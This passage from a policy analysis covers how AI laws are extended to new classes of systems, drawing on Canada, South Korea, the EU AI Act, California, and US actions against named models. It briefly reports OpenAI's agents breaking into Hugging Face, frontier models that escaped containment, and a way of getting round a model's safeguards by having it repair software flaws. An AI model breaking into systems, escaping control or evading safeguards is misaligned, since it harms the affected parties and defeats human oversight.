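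Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never reached a final vote. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define that term later, so companies and rights groups had to debate the law without knowing what it would cover. In late 2023 the government proposed a list of high-impact uses. A parliamentary committee was still working on the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament's session ended, so all unfinished bills lapsed.

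The immediate cause of the bill's failure had nothing to do with AI. But the bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years, and a clearer one might have passed in that time. Its main weakness was that it didn't define which systems it covered, a flaw that a narrow law can also have. Combining it with the privacy bill delayed it further, because legislators had to settle two difficult subjects at once.

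### South Korea's first year

South Korea has shown that a broad AI law can start on time. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on January 22, 2026. It sets duties for high-impact AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending; labeling rules for generative AI; and safety requirements for models trained with very large amounts of compute. The act thus covers most of the classes that American states have handled separately.

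South Korea's law also requires less of companies than the EU's act does. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If compliance costs were near the European estimates, a company could find it cheaper to pay the fine, although customers and the risk of bad publicity might still persuade it to comply.

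Because of the grace period, the first year can show whether companies understand the law and whether officials can answer their questions, but not whether officials can enforce the duties against a company that resists them. Late January 2027 is the earliest that enforcement could be tested. South Korea's experience so far resembles that of California, where a frontier law passed once its duties became lighter. A government can bring many kinds of AI under one law if its requirements are light at first, but it still has to find the staff, standards and political support to require more.

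## What should trigger an extension, and which rules carry over

A government that starts by regulating a narrow class of systems or imposing light duties has to decide later when to go further. Legislators can prepare by writing a trigger into the first law, meaning an event or finding that obliges officials to consider an extension. They also have to choose who decides whether to extend the rules, and someone has to work out which existing duties make sense for the new class.

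### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Who has to show what | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | A company, victim or investigator shows that an excluded product caused serious harm, or nearly did | The harm comes first, and companies outside the law may not have to report it |
| Measured capability | A developer or government laboratory shows that a model has a dangerous ability | Nobody tests the model, or the test measures the wrong ability |
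| Same job as a covered product | A regulator or a covered competitor shows that people use both products for the same purpose | A general assistant can do a little of almost every job |
| Migration | A regulator shows that products moved into the excluded class after the rule took effect | Nobody counted the products beforehand |
| Fixed review date | Nobody has to show anything for the review to begin | Officials decide that it is too early to change anything |

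Incidents have influenced legislators more than anything else, but they are poorly recorded. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company disclosed the incident to European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in that case but may not require one for future incidents. In a statement about a panel on such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate.

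A capability test can trigger an extension before anyone gets hurt, if it measures the right capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits for general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests. One remedy they suggest is to audit any system that meets at least one of several thresholds.

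A regulator might decide whether to extend rules by comparing what products do, and therapy chatbots show why. In the EU, a chatbot marketed as a treatment for a particular mental health condition probably counts as a medical device and faces strict controls. A company can usually avoid those controls by marketing a chatbot that offers much the same conversation as a "wellbeing" tool. Companies subject to the controls have a commercial reason to point out such rivals. But two products can do the same job with very different risks. For example, an employer could rank applicants with a spreadsheet or a hiring program, and the risks would be very different.

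Showing that products or users have moved from one class to another requires data on both classes. American auditors could detect that smokers' tobacco had changed class because they had monthly sales figures for each kind. Few AI regulators have similar data on the products their laws don't cover.

Since each trigger can fail, a legislature may want more than one. Suppose a law leaves out 20 classes of AI, of which four are dangerous. Each of two independent triggers detects a dangerous class half the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 percent of the time. If either trigger is enough, officials will on average find three of the four dangerous classes and wrongly flag about three harmless ones. If the law requires both, they will on average find only one dangerous class, and will rarely flag a harmless one. It therefore makes sense to let any single trigger start an investigation, but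 to require more evidence before imposing expensive duties.

### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission three ways to extend its stricter rules without a new statute. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, change the compute threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, or designate a single model as having systemic risk. New bans still need legislation.

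The Commission can add a high-risk use only if it falls within one of the act's eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that the risk is no longer high and that the removal would not reduce people's overall protection. It must consider every year whether the list needs to change.

The first of these reviews, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), proposed no additions. Officials examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that relies mostly on news coverage. Almost half fell outside the act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent deserved closer study, and a third of those, or roughly 380, concerned areas on the high-risk list. The Commission found a considerable number of incidents that no listed use clearly covered, many of them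 political deepfakes. The database's summaries were often too short for officials to classify an incident with confidence.

About a fifth of the 547 people and organizations that answered a consultation suggested adding new uses or areas, or widening the existing uses. They mentioned software that screens tenants, prices car insurance or collects debts. Seven national governments wrote that they saw no need to change the list yet. The Commission decided to monitor several of the suggested uses, mainly because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them.

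Two months after the review, the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses until December 2027, so the experience that was the reason for waiting will also come later. That experience may reveal little about the systems the list leaves out. The Commission found that most therapy chatbots fit no listed use, so the duties will not require companies to collect evidence about them. If these chatbots also fall outside the eight areas, the Commission cannot add them to the list, and it does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

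The power to add uses may not be available yet. *Article 7*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision, gives December 2027 as the date the provision starts to apply to listed uses.

The review identified one gap that needed prompt attention. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation did not cover systems that make sexual deepfakes, because those systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. By then, the Grok scandal had already prompted Parliament and the national governments to start working on the new ban. The review covered only incidents up to May 2025, so it could not have alerted them to Grok.

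The Commission has not changed the compute threshold either. It is supposed to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, but the presumption still begins at 10^25 operations. Article 52, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets the Commission designate a single model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It appointed the panel only in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to November, including questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, but mentions no formal alert.

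### Purpose clauses and limits on discretion

California's SB 53 gives officials less power. From 2027 they make yearly recommendations on its definitions, but these have no effect unless legislators pass them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold itself from 2027, though only the legislature could have changed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

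Arnold and Bernardo, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, advised California on this problem while Bommasani and colleagues were finishing their report to the governor. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), they called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They thought lawmakers resist it because companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law, and agencies may lack the expertise.

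They recommended reviews on a predictable timetable, with set procedures and public comment, to reduce surprises. The law should name a competent agency and give it enough money, data and expert help to make changes between reviews. To prevent overreach, they proposed a purpose clause, a sentence in the law that limits what future updates may cover. For example, it might allow the agency to add only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. It could also direct the agency to leave out models that it is confident pose little danger.

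A purpose clause would therefore determine which extensions need a new vote. Under the example above, an agency could add a small model that led its field in biology but could not use a law on catastrophic risk to regulate an ordinary companion app. Arnold and Bernardo regarded this restriction as an advantage, since legislators are more willing to delegate a power when they can see where it ends. The drawback is that the agency has to go back to the legislature when an unexpected danger falls outside the clause.

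They suggested a similar compromise for models whose weights anyone can download. These models would be exempt at first. The agency could restrict them only by showing that they materially increased a specific risk, that milder measures would not be enough, and that the restriction was narrow.

U.S. federal agencies also face legal limits on how they update definitions. An agency normally has to publish a proposed change and respond to comments, which can take several months to several years. White House review of an economically significant rule typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did when it waived a 30-day waiting period for its October 2023 rule on AI chips.

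Courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had clearly authorized the department to define the term. An agency that wants to extend a frontier law would be safest with explicit permission to do so. If that permission covered only the compute figure, the agency might be unable to switch to a better measure.

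### Action against named models in June 2026

A government can avoid definitions by acting against one model at a time. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order provided for a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities but ruled out using it as authority for mandatory licensing.

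Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed officials were worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration of this method and found that other public models could discover the same flaws without it.

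The government relaxed the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimizing the problem, and the government may have had information it did not share. But officials published no test or threshold, so other developers could not tell whether a similar finding would lead to controls on their own models. On June 26 OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. Officials completed the voluntary framework in August but did not release it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

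Critics with very different politics objected to this procedure. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise" and noted that nobody had reported an expert evaluation. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the progressive Center for American Progress, Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, but warned that a president could use the same power to punish enemies or favor friends. He wanted Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute made the process fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

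The June action was much faster than any of the EU's procedures. A temporary order like it could protect the public while an agency prepared a general rule, but it is a poor substitute for that rule because it applies only to the models officials happen to notice.

### Duties that fit other classes

A duty is worth extending to a new class of AI system only if that class can cause the harm the duty addresses and the companies in that class can comply. The table applies this test to three kinds of product that the frontier laws usually leave out.

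| Duty | Companion app on a licensed model | Hiring software | Specialized biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Fits, if the law counts events such as self-harm | Fits poorly, because bias rarely appears in one event | Fits |
| Publish basic facts about the system | Fits | Fits | Fits, without details that would help someone misuse it |
| Test for catastrophic misuse | Mainly a job for the original laboratory | Does not fit | Fits, for biology only |
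| Test for bias in decisions | Usually does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Protect minors in conversation | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Incident reporting carries over easily because regulators can reuse the forms, deadlines and staff, but they still have to define an incident for each class of system. Suppose a program recommends 50 of every 100 younger applicants but only 35 of every 100 equally qualified older ones. No single rejection looks like an accident, so a regulator would learn more from yearly statistics than from incident reports due within 72 hours.

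Tests for catastrophic misuse carry over much less well. A hiring program cannot help anyone build a weapon, and testing it for that ability would take money its maker could spend checking for bias. Even where such tests fit, small companies may not be able to afford them. Arnold and Bernardo suggest requiring smaller developers to submit some reports but not to run the full evaluations. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to afford even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product.

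The purpose of a duty also determines whether it should apply to a model's copies. When a developer distills a large model into several similar smaller ones, separate paperwork for each adds little. But Arnold and Bernardo think a rule against a particular misuse may have to cover the copies too, because people could otherwise switch to them.

Duties carry over most completely between similar uses. The AI Act already covers software that assesses a borrower's credit. Software that screens tenants also uses financial records to assess whether someone is trustworthy, so most of the same requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight would make sense for it too.

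The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is worded so that it can apply to many kinds of product. A company may not sell a system intended to produce such images. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the images without significant technical changes. A general image generator can therefore comply by adding effective safeguards, but a "nudification" app cannot comply because it is intended to make these images.

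### Specialized biological models

Some models learn from biological sequence data instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them for legitimate work, but such a model could also increase the risk of serious misuse. These models can be much smaller than frontier models, so the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would not cover one trained with 10^24 operations, however dangerous it was.

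Only the temporary definition in President Biden's 2023 order clearly covered specialized biological models. It set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for them. The order's main definition would have left most of them out, because it described models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights and many possible uses. President Trump revoked the order, including the lower threshold, on his first day in office in 2025.

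If a state wanted to extend its frontier law to biological models, an incident would be a bad trigger, since the first one might be a catastrophe. Evidence of migration would not help, because these models were outside the frontier laws from the beginning. A capability test is the most suitable trigger, but it would have to measure abilities in biology.

Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 would be a clumsy way to cover models trained on biological data, because it would also cover every ordinary language model above it, including many that small companies build. A separate threshold for biological models would avoid this, but it might still miss some important developers. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, and the heavier duties in all three states apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Legislators would therefore also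 have to change the exemption and the revenue test.

A state could extend the duties in two steps. Developers above the lower threshold would first tell the state what they had trained, who could use it and what safeguards it had. Specialists would then examine the models most open to misuse. Suppose the reports listed 200 models and the specialists judged that 20 could contribute to serious harm. The state would need stricter rules for those 20, and developers of the other 180 would only have to report. The full frontier duties would fit less well, because rules about cyberattacks or agents that escape control have little to do with biological models.

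### Extension by default

Every procedure described so far requires someone to act before the law covers a new class. Legislators could instead set a date on which the rule will extend automatically unless a regulator exempts the class. American chemicals law similarly covers new chemicals by default. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any chemical not on it counts as new and needs the agency's permission.

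In the two-period example, automatic extension costs less on average than waiting if officials are more likely to exempt a class they learn is harmless than legislators are to extend the rule to a class they learn is dangerous. Waiting costs $(80 − 30*qs*) million on average, where *s* is the chance of learning whether the excluded class is dangerous and *q* is the chance that legislators then extend the rule if it is. Automatic extension always covers a dangerous class in the second period, but officials may learn that a class is harmless and still not exempt it. If they exempt it with probability *e*, the average cost is $(80 − 30*es*) million.

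The two formulas differ only in *e*, the chance that a regulator exempts a harmless class, and *q*, the chance that a legislature covers a dangerous one. On these numbers, a default is therefore better if *e* is higher than *q*. With an 80 percent chance of learning the truth, a *q* of 50 percent gives a cost of $68 million, while an *e* of 90 percent gives $58.4 million. Extending the rule at once would cost $60 million.

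There are good reasons to expect a high *e*. Companies that make harmless products know them well and would have a strong motive to send the regulator evidence. A default therefore puts the burden of proving safety on those best able to meet it, whereas the EPA had to find evidence against thousands of chemicals itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant exemptions quickly, and Arnold and Bernardo would exempt models that had been in use for months without contributing materially to the risk. In the United States, an extension that Congress wrote into the statute would also be harder to challenge than one an agency adopted on its own.

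But the example assumed a 50 percent chance that the class was dangerous. If the chance is 10 percent and the other figures stay the same, automatic extension costs about $25 million on average, and waiting for legislators costs about $14 million. Most of the difference comes from harmless classes that the law covers because nobody knows enough about them. Making only registration and incident reporting automatic would reduce this cost.

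Officials may also be slow to grant exemptions, since the public will blame them if an exempt product hurts someone but will rarely notice a useful product that the rules kept off the market. Small companies may be unable to pay for the evidence they need. Large companies can lobby to move the date, as small listed companies successfully did when American law was due to require audits of their financial controls.

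A default also works only for classes that legislators can describe in advance, such as developers just below a compute threshold. They could not have scheduled an extension to companion chatbots before anyone had built them.
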